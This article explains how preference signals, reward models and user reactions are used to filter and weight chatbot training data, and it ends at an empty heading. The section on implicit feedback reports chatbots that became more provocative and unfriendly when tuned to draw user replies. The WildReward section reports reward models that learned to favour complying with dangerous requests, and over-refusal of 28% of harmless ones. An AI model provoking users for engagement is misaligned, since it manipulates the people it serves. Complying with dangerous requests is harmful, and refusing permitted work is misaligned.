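# Using human preferences to select and weight training data for dialogue models

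## Dialogue training data, reward scores and weighted losses

Preference-based data selection uses people's likes and dislikes to decide what a dialogue model trains on. A dialogue model is a language model that answers a person's messages, as ChatGPT does. Its developers usually have more conversations than they want it to imitate, including logs of earlier versions, replies by paid writers and replies the model itself has produced. They score this material, then either drop the low-scoring examples or give them less weight in training. The scores come from a reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements to rate how much people would like a reply, or more directly from users, who press a thumbs-up button or rephrase a question after a useless answer.

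### What a dialogue model learns from

A dialogue example consists of the conversation so far (the context, x) and the reply that the model is to learn from (y). The context includes the user's last message, the earlier turns on both sides, and often a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user does not see. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the chat template, the code that converts all this into one string of tokens (words or fragments of words) with markers for who is speaking.

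A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a reply of n tokens gives the probability of the whole reply:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the dialogue model seen as a probability distribution over replies to a context. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply's probability is their product, 0.36.

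Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that the given replies become more probable. It does this by lowering the loss

L = −Σ log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over the dialogue examples. The reply with probability 0.36 adds −log 0.36 ≈ 1.02 to the loss (logarithms here are natural ones). Had the model already given it a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11. Training code normally masks the context, meaning that the user's words do not enter the loss, and so, in Lambert's words, the "completions are what the model actually learns from".

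When a conversation has several assistant replies, developers can train on only the last one or on all of them. They can also turn a conversation with ten replies into ten examples, each with its own context. The choice matters once the data includes scores. If a user gives a thumbs-up to the last of ten replies and the developers train on every reply, they also train on nine that nobody rated.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce replies in the same proportions as its data. This suits estimating a distribution but is often wrong for building an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers, but imitating all the data would make it do roughly that.

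### One question, four replies

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is still safe to eat. The developers have four candidate replies, and a reward model has scored each one. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | No, throw it away. Bacteria can grow in rice at room temperature and leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Next time, put leftovers in the fridge within an hour. | 2 |
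| B | Better not. Rice that has been out all night can make you ill. | 1 |
| C | That depends on the rice and on how warm your kitchen is. | 0 |
| D | Yes, it's fine, as long as you reheat it until it is steaming hot. | −1 |

If the developers fine-tune on all four replies equally, they teach the model to tell one person in four that the rice is fine.

### From comparisons to scores

People rarely assign numbers like these directly. Annotators find it easier to say which of two replies is better, so the data usually consists of preference pairs, each with two replies to the same context, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert points out that the chosen reply need not be correct, only better than the alternative. An annotator who sees only C and D will probably pick C, even though C wouldn't help someone cooking rice.

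The Bradley-Terry model links such choices to scores. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For A against B the scores are 2 and 1, and the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. For A against D it gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), about 0.95. So even with a gap of three points, the model expects about one judge in twenty to prefer the reply that could make the user ill.

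To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number at the end of the reply. They then fit it to preference pairs by lowering

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

with y⁺ for the chosen reply and y⁻ for the rejected one. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. With the scores in the table, a pair that marks A over B contributes a loss of 0.31, and a pair that marks A over D contributes 0.05, since the scores already agree with it. A pair with D marked over A, perhaps because an annotator clicked the wrong button, contributes 3.05. The pull on the score difference is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice: 0.27, 0.05 and 0.95 for these three cases. Surprising labels pull hardest, whether or not they are right.

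The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave every probability unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the same holds for any amount that depends only on the context. The comparisons establish that A beats B on the rice question, but not that a reward of 1 here means the same as a reward of 1 on a question about tax law. Reward models do generalise across contexts, and developers often shift the scores to an average of zero, so the numbers are not arbitrary. Still, ranking replies to one question relies on what the comparisons measured, while using a single cut-off for a whole dataset relies on score differences between contexts, which the comparisons did not determine.

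Instead of using a trained scorer, developers can also prompt a general language model to pick the better reply. Lambert reports that these LLM judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward model benchmarks.

### Training on pairs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback:

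maximise (average reward of the policy's replies) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

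r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both replies in a pair share the same context and therefore the same Z(x). Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which only looks at differences, and the impossible term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The implicit reward is β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It is positive for replies that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable.

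For the pair A over D with β = 0.1, the policy starts equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of D, the implicit rewards become 0.07 and −0.07 and the loss falls to 0.63. If training instead halves the probability of A and cuts that of D to an eighth, the gap between the implicit rewards is the same, so the loss is also 0.63, although the model has become less likely to give the good answer. Lambert describes DPO runs in which the probabilities of both replies fall, and that of the rejected reply falls further.

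DPO also weights its training pairs. The gradient for each pair includes the factor σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)), where r̂ is the implicit reward, so pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

### A weight on every example

Most of the methods for selecting replies fit into one formula, the supervised loss with a weight in front of each term:

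L = −Σ w(x, y) log π(y | x)

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning sets every example's weight w to 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that this is the standard maximum-likelihood choice but spends effort on examples the model has already mastered. Filtering sets w to 1 for the examples that stay and 0 for the rest. Reweighting also allows values between 0 and 1, or above 1. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives each token, rather than each example, its own weight.

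For a single context and a policy flexible enough to fit anything, the loss is lowest when each reply's probability is proportional to its weight. If all four rice replies have a weight of 1, the target is 25% each. A filter that keeps rewards of 1 and above gives A and B 50% each and removes the other two. A mild reweighting, such as w = reward + 2, gives weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the targets are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the bad advice in D becomes rarer but stays in the mix. Some schemes use exponentials of the reward instead, which reduce the weight of low-scoring replies more sharply. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes training with positive rewards as weights as imitation of a reward-weighted version of the data.

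If D has a negative weight, such as w = −1, the loss decreases without bound as the probability of D approaches zero. Le Roux and colleagues show that this can ruin the model's parameters, and that filtering is stable because it discards the negative examples. However, the model then learns nothing from those examples.

Developers can apply weights to replies, whole conversations, preference pairs or users. When they choose among replies, the context stays the same and only the answer changes, so the model still trains on the rice question, with A as the target reply. When they choose among whole conversations, every reply in a conversation gets the same weight, and dropping the conversation removes the question too. A strict filter on conversations can leave little data on the topics the old model handled badly, because those conversations score low. For preference pairs, w multiplies the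 DPO loss of each pair. Four replies make six possible pairs, and preferring A to D teaches the model a cruder distinction than preferring A to B. Developers can also weight users, so that each person's contributions count for more or less depending on how reliable their reactions seem.

### Where selection meets reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the same reward model. In REINFORCE, its simplest form, the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the update is the reward times the gradient of log π(y | x). This is the weighted loss with w equal to the reward. The main difference is that selection works on existing replies, perhaps from people or another model, while reinforcement learning scores fresh replies from the policy as it changes. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) adds that, in common practice, reinforcement learning also usually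 penalizes drift from the starting model and multiplies each update by an advantage, a measure of how much better the reply did than expected.

The border blurs as soon as developers repeat the selection. If they sample several replies from the current model, train on the best, and sample again from the result, they are doing something that Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, call arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the link from the other side: fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when the reward is sparse. A bound of this kind follows from the inequality z ≥ 1 + log z. Let μ be the distribution that produced the data and let z = π/μ. Then, for rewards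 that are never negative,

average of R under π = average of (π/μ) R under μ ≥ average of R (1 + log(π/μ)) under μ

and the only part of the right-hand side that depends on π is the reward-weighted log-likelihood. The two sides are equal when π = μ and drift apart as the policy leaves its data behind, which is a reason to draw new samples now and then.

Experiments suggest that a model forgets less of what it could already do when it trains on replies it produced recently. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, using correct replies from a larger model. Accuracy rose by 25.2 points on that task but fell by an average of 27.8 on others. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the gain was 18.4 points and the loss was 3.4. In further tests, Qwen models generated new samples at the start of each epoch (one pass over the training prompts) and were fine-tuned on a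 filtered set of them. This matched the gains of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting, but using filtered samples from the initial model alone did not. These tasks had checkable answers, so the result applies to human preferences only by analogy.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy et al. (2026) prove that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback reach the same solution under idealised assumptions, chiefly that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. They then compared the two routes on summarising posts, using the DPO loss for both. One model trained on the original preference pairs. For the other, a reward model fitted to those same pairs ranked 25 new samples per prompt, and the top and bottom samples became the new pair, with no further human labels. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred a 1.4-billion-parameter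 model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after training on the original pairs and 56.1% after training on the new ones. Swamy et al. favour the explanation that recognising a good reply is simpler to learn than writing one, so the same comparisons produce a better model when they are first used to train a scorer.

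## Turning user reactions into scores

Annotators are paid to compare replies. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes rarely grade it, but they react by pressing a button, complaining, rephrasing their question, copying the answer or leaving. Developers can turn these reactions into many more labels than paid annotators can provide, although most of these users don't intend to judge the replies.

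### From a conversation to a label

Suppose the user with the leftover rice gets reply D, which says that reheating makes it safe, and writes back, "Are you sure? I read that reheating doesn't help." To get a label from this, a developer must first decide whether the message reacts to the reply or opens a new subject. Here the user is doubting the reply, so most schemes would record something negative for reply D.

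Labelled examples can go straight into training, but developers more often fit a scorer to them first. The scorer has to predict the reaction from the context and the reply alone, which makes it usable on replies that no user has read. (One recent method, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), does without scores and trains on how the follow-up message changes the model's own token probabilities.)

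| Reaction | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart | The user chose to judge this reply | The reason, and the opinion of everyone who pressed nothing |
| Upvotes on a public comment | Approval from many readers | How many people saw the comment |
| Follow-up message | What went wrong, often in words | Whether a user who changes the subject was content |
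| Length of the next message | Effort | Whether interest or anger lay behind it |
| Continuing or leaving | Whether the user had more to say | Whether someone who left had found the answer |
| Mouse and gaze | Which parts the user looked at | Whether the user lingered from interest or confusion |

Buttons give the plainest signal, and Meta has trained a reward model on heart reactions, but few people press them. Users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put online in 2022, rated about 5–6% of its messages, according to Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*. It is tempting to count silence as disapproval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) sets out why that fails, using copying as the example. A user copies a reply only if they like it and also act on it:

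P(copy) = P(likes the reply) × P(copies, given that they like it)

If 600 of 1,000 users like a reply and 5% of those 600 copy it, the reply gets 30 copies, and 570 of the 970 users who didn't copy it still liked it. The share of users who copy a reply they like also varies with the request, since people paste code into other programs but have little reason to paste small talk. A scorer trained on raw copy counts would therefore partly learn what kind of text is worth pasting.

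*Learning through Discernment* (2026) points out that actions have an advantage over words because politeness doesn't affect them. A customer who gives up may still thank the assistant, but won't buy anything. However, the same action can have opposite meanings. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. When someone spends more than 30 seconds on a page they clicked, search engineers usually count that in the page's favour. For the summary, it could mean that the answer was missing something or that it made the reader curious. Wang and colleagues therefore have a language model interpret each action using the query, the summary and the page, and then predict satisfaction.

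### Upvotes and exposure

Search engineers often treat a click as a preference for one result over another, not as an absolute rating. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to Reddit. Its system, DialogRPT, treats a comment as a reply and the thread above it as the context. It predicts three kinds of feedback: the number of direct replies (width), the length of the longest exchange that follows (depth), and upvotes minus downvotes. Width and depth are strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.86), but both are only weakly correlated with votes (about 0.35 and 0.33).

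Raw counts depend heavily on exposure. A dull comment in a busy forum can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet forum, and early comments get more feedback of every kind. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of comments that had the same parent and had appeared within an hour of each other. The gap in feedback had to exceed a threshold, and a comment with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the rejected one. Two answers posted 20 minutes apart with net votes of 14 and 2 could form a pair. If the second had arrived a day later, the rules would have excluded it, because its low count might only mean that readers had moved on. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used for ordinary reward models.

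After training on 133 million pairs (some of them for a separate classifier that recognises human-written replies), DialogRPT picked the comment with more net votes 68% of the time. It picked the comment with greater depth 70% of the time and the one with greater width 75% of the time. Ranking comments by the probability an existing dialogue model assigned them did no better than chance.

Reddit feedback was a weaker guide to what people want from a chatbot. The researchers showed judges 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and asked which one they would rather send or receive. A weighted mix of the three feedback scores predicted the choice 63% of the time, or 79% when the score also included how human the reply seemed. In the fitted mix, votes had a weight of 1.0, depth 0.48 and width −0.50, so replies likely to attract many separate answers lost points. Gao and colleagues also accept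 that the pairing rules leave some distortion, because visibility and social influence can still differ between two comments from the same hour.

### Complaints as training material

Asking users what was wrong with a reply gives information that a vote doesn't. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from the user's latest message whether the conversation was going well. Crowdworkers had rated its replies from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to keep the classes apart. When estimated satisfaction fell below 0.5, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and used the answer as a training example. When the estimate was higher, the bot stored the user's own message as an example of how to talk, which works for small talk because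 both sides do the same thing.

With 20,000 ordinary training examples, the bot picked the human reply out of 20 candidates 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was only 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%. When Hancock and colleagues also trained the bot with 20,000 ordinary examples on its own replies, accuracy fell to 19.3%. Using only the replies that the satisfaction classifier approved of brought accuracy to 22.7%, still lower than without them. The test counted only human-written replies as correct, which may explain part of the drop.

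JUICER, a system by Shi and colleagues, turns complaints into corrected replies. It starts from conversations in which crowdworkers labelled every reply as good or bad and wrote what was wrong with the bad ones. To imitate real use, the researchers hid 80% of the labels but kept the written complaints. They trained a classifier on the remaining labels and used it to fill in the missing ones. A second model then received each bad reply with its context and the complaint, and generated 60 candidate corrections. The researchers kept the candidate that the classifier scored highest, or dropped the example if it classified all 60 as bad. They then trained the chatbot on the good and the corrected replies.

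Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", identify a bad reply but don't suggest a better one. Shi and colleagues kept only the cases, about 62%, where the bot's actual next reply was close in meaning to the complaint, which they took as a sign that the complaint was specific enough to act on.

In live conversations, crowdworkers marked 33.2% of the original chatbot's replies as good, compared with 41.9% after JUICER. A second version, also trained to avoid the bad replies, reached 45.5%, close to the 47.0% of the best model trained with all the labels. The overall rating of the conversations barely changed with the first version (3.09 out of 5 before and 3.06 after) but rose to 3.34 with the second.

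The classifier's accuracy depended on users complaining about bad replies. On conversations with crowdworkers, who had to explain every bad reply, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good replies and on bad ones) was about 75% when it saw only the context and the reply. Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95%. On conversations with real users of BlenderBot 3, who don't have to explain bad replies, adding the next message raised it only from 57% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

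### Replies that keep people talking

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers on 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and the users' answers to them, without annotating the conversations. The classifiers predicted whether the user would answer, whether the answer would be long, and whether it would be positive or joyful. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared these replies with those of the unmodified chatbot. GPT-3.5 tagged undesirable behaviour, and its tags matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

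| Signal the chatbot maximised | Wins minus losses against the baseline (points) | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
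| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the gains of 12.0 and 9.5 points are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Maximising the chance of any answer didn't improve the chatbot's replies and produced the most controversial ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that a provocative message can get one more response from the user. Rewarding long user answers gave the largest gain in preference but also more unfriendly replies, perhaps because an annoyed user writes at length. Rewarding joyful ones halved the share of controversial replies. The researchers don't see this as purely good, since a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations about injustice or bad luck. With every signal, the chatbot asked for information more often, which is an easy way to get an answer whether or not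 the user benefits.

### Reading feedback with a language model

Length and mood summarize a user's message only crudely, and a language model can read the message itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort spontaneous feedback into one positive and four negative types. One of the three researchers annotated 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the conversations.

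| Type of feedback | Typical wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Positive | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These categories can be hard to tell apart. An annotator could label the message about reheated rice as a request for clarification or a correction, depending on which of its two sentences they take as the main point. A request for clarification may even follow a reply that was on the right track. Users seem to have become more forthcoming with feedback, though. A sample of 100 conversations from the 2019 self-feeding chatbot contained only 11 cases of negative feedback, although the bot made 48 errors.

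The researchers then gave the definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and had it mark feedback in the whole collection. On the hand-annotated conversations, it found 58 of the 101 cases and marked 76 other passages by mistake, but it never confused positive with negative feedback. When the researchers left the definitions out of the prompt and asked for passages that revealed satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched a real case. The run on the whole collection produced 173,859 examples, with about 15 negative ones for each positive.

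Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on 8,448 replies that had received positive feedback. A human annotator preferred the tuned models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had no chat training, so almost any reasonable conversations would have improved them. To test this, the researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on an equal number of randomly chosen chats. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on random chats beat the original 75% of the time, and the model trained on replies with positive feedback beat it 78% of the time. The gap was 4 points when one reward model was the judge and 6 points with another. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to chat, and the choice of examples added a few points. Adding negative examples with KTO, a method for training on good and bad replies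 without pairing them, raised the win rate under GPT-4 to 79%.

### WildReward

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on user reactions alone, without preference pairs. The reactions came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team had the open model gpt-oss-120b classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a manual check, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. The other 14% were related follow-up questions, which might indicate that the user was interested.

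For the full dataset the researchers used five levels of satisfaction:

1. explicit rejection
2. error correction
3. neutral or ambiguous
4. positive engagement, such as an enthusiastic follow-up question
5. explicit satisfaction

The classifier was instructed to choose the neutral level unless it had strong evidence for another. Peng and colleagues then relabelled neutral messages as positive if they were within two turns of a positive message and similar to it in meaning. This added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They had checked the idea on only 20 examples, 90% of which supported it. After correcting for refusals, they dropped the remaining neutral messages and kept about 186,000 examples.

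Some of these labels are an LLM's judgment of the reply rather than a user's reaction to it. When a user's message is unclear, the classifier's instructions allow it to assess the reply instead, and to record positive engagement for a good reply or rejection for a bad one. The reward model learns from a mixture of user reactions and LLM judgments.

With the neutral level gone, the other four become the numbers 1 to 4. These have an order, but there is no reason to think that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal regression avoids that assumption. The model estimates three probabilities for each reply: that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss for an example with label y is

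L = −Σₖ [ 1(y > k) log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

where x stands for the conversation and the reply together, and 1(y > k) is 1 if the label exceeds k and 0 otherwise. The score of a reply is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

If the user answers reply B from the rice example, the short warning, with "Good to know! Is pasta the same?", that is positive engagement, so y = 3. If the model's three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.8 ≈ 0.84. The first two terms push the first two probabilities up, and the last pushes the third down. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7, which is the average label under these probabilities.

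Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these numbers refer to the same four levels in every context, which gives some reason to use a single cut-off for a whole dataset. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 other WildChat replies by measuring how often a well-received reply outscored a badly received one from a different conversation. WildReward did much better than conventional reward models. But the test labels came from a pipeline similar to the one used for the training labels, and they had removed complaints that they considered a matter of personal taste.

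WildReward, which has 8 billion parameters, had mixed results on standard benchmarks against eight conventional reward models with up to 70 billion parameters. It led on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a good style can disguise a wrong answer, with 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best model. It also led narrowly on a test of factual correctness. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, while the best model scored 95.1% and only one of the eight scored lower than WildReward. WildReward was built on Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind its rivals, so its wins may not be due entirely to user feedback.

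Reward models improved with more examples and also, when dataset size was equal, with data from ten times as many users. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled eight replies to each prompt and applied DPO to the ones WildReward scored highest and lowest. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

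### The 572 refusals

People who ask a chatbot for something dangerous tend to complain when it refuses, and a reward model trained on those complaints as they stand learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find justified refusals that had been labeled negative, and corrected about 572 of these labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. They then retrained the 4-billion-parameter WildReward without this correction, without the recovered positives, and without either. To pass their test, the reward model has to score a refusal higher when the request is harmful and a helpful answer higher when it is harmless.

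| Training data | Correct on justified refusals | Correct on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the 572 corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the recovered positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Leaving out the corrections changed scores for chat, mathematics and code by about a point. On harmful requests, the uncorrected model did far worse than chance, so it had learned to favor complying. The corrected model gets nine in ten of these right, but it also ranks a refusal higher for 28% of the harmless requests, up from 3% without the corrections.

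Peng and colleagues present the correction as a clear improvement, and it raises the plain average of the two columns from 63% to 81%, but real traffic isn't split evenly between the two kinds of request. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad and the benchmark's error rates held in practice, the correction would do more good than harm only when more than about 29% of requests deserved a refusal. If 1% did, wrongly favouring a dangerous answer would have to be about 40 times as bad as wrongly favouring a refusal for the correction to help. That ratio may be far too low for instructions on making a weapon and is probably too high for mildly rude jokes.

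The side effect is odd because the checking step was meant to separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones, and complaints about the latter should have kept their negative labels. It possibly occurred because the data contains few refusals, so a few hundred labels determine how the model scores all of them. Adding more examples of wrongly refused harmless requests might correct this, but the experiment didn't test it.

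### Mouse and gaze

Users read replies even when they write nothing back, so their reading behaviour can still be recorded. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid crowdworkers and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The workers questioned two language models at once about topics they knew little about, saw the answers side by side and said which they preferred, giving 695 comparisons.

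The choices were hard to predict from the text. A reward model given only the question and the answers was right 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 53% of the time. A random forest, which averages many small decision trees, reached 64% when it was also given data on the workers' behaviour, such as how long they spent on each answer and how far into it they got. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll.

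The 64% accuracy is probably a little high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. The sample is also small, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the replies out of 10. Preferences predicted from text raised the average grade by 0.12 points over supervised fine-tuning, and those from the forest without gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise in the gaze data. In a check with human judges, limited to 30 prompts and one model, the forest's preferences again gave better results than the text-only ones.

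Unlike WildReward, this reward model needs the recording as an input, so it can't score a reply until somebody has read it. Every new round of training would need new readers. Chang and colleagues also warn that companies might start tracking people's mouse or eye movements without their consent.

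## Filtering an existing set of conversations by quality score

Developers can use a scorer trained on annotators' comparisons or user reactions to score every example in a set of conversations they already own. They then drop examples below a cut-off or keep the best-scoring share, remove near-duplicates and fine-tune on the rest. Unlike methods that sample new replies and keep the best, filtering can't help with a question if the corpus has no good answer to it.

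### Where to cut

Most questions in a fixed corpus have only one reply, so developers can't rank it against other replies to the same question. They usually apply one cut-off score to the whole corpus instead, although scores for different questions may not be comparable. If a reward model scores tax answers two points lower than equally good cooking answers, a cut-off of 1 keeps reply B, the short warning about rice, but drops tax answers as good as reply A.

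*Magpie* (2024), a collection of synthetic chats, offers two kinds of filter. One sets a minimum reward for the reply. The other sets a minimum for how far the reply's reward exceeds that of an untuned model's reply to the same instruction, which cancels out anything the reward model adds or subtracts for the topic.

The open recipe for *SmolLM2* (2025), a small language model, starts from a million three-turn conversations generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The developers used smaller Llama models to check the instructions for quality and safety, and filtered the conversations by quality using scores from the reward model ArmoRM. They then used embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings) to remove near-duplicates.

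Other recipes use an LLM judge, and the share of examples that pass a given threshold depends on the judge. *Bagpiper* (2026), a paper on an audio model, kept training examples whose scores on five criteria averaged more than 3. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, 75% of the examples passed, while all of them passed with gpt-oss-120b, which gave three quarters of the examples 4.75 or more.

### AlpaGasus and Deita

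*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of each reply, from 0 to 5, in the 52,002 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Only 9,229 examples scored 4.5 or higher. GPT-4 rated LLaMA models fine-tuned on these examples above models fine-tuned on the full set, and training the 7-billion-parameter version took 14 minutes instead of 80. Three people also compared the two 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered data won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64.

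Training on the filtered examples also gave better results than training on 9,000 random ones. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, the full set was still best. The smaller model scored 40.9% with all the data, 38.8% with the filtered data and 36.9% with the random sample. A looser threshold of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and produced a model about as good as the original.

ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar grades when it sees them one at a time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, tried to get finer distinctions for their system, Deita. They had ChatGPT improve each reply in a set of 2,000 examples five times in succession, then grade all six versions side by side. They trained a LLaMA model to predict these grades. They trained a second scorer, for the complexity of instructions, in the same way, except that ChatGPT made the instructions harder instead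 of improving the replies.

Deita multiplies each example's quality score by its complexity score, sorts the examples by the result, and works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one it has already chosen. Multiplication favours hard questions. An excellent reply to the rice question, with a quality of 5 and a complexity of 1, scores 5, while a mediocre reply to a tax question, with 3 for each, scores 9.

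Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the system on two pools, one of 300,000 examples from the training sets of strong chatbots and one of 100,000 lower-quality, more repetitive examples. For each test, they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 6,000 examples, and GPT-4 graded its answers to the MT-Bench questions out of 10.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Clean pool | Dirty pool |
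|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's grades, as in AlpaGasus (from a sample of 50,000) | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Longest replies | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Deita's quality scorer (from a sample of 50,000) | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Deita's quality scorer (from the whole pool) | 6.19 | 5.67 |

AlpaGasus-style grading did worse than random selection in both pools, even though half of the dirty pool was the Alpaca data it had worked on. In the dirty pool, choosing the longest replies worked about as well as the trained scorer. The scorer may have learned partly to recognise length, or GPT-4 may have given longer replies higher grades.

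The full system, with complexity and the similarity check, scored 6.46 on the clean pool. Liu and colleagues found that 3,000 examples chosen this way matched all 300,000, and that scores eventually fell as they added more.

### Turns and whole conversations

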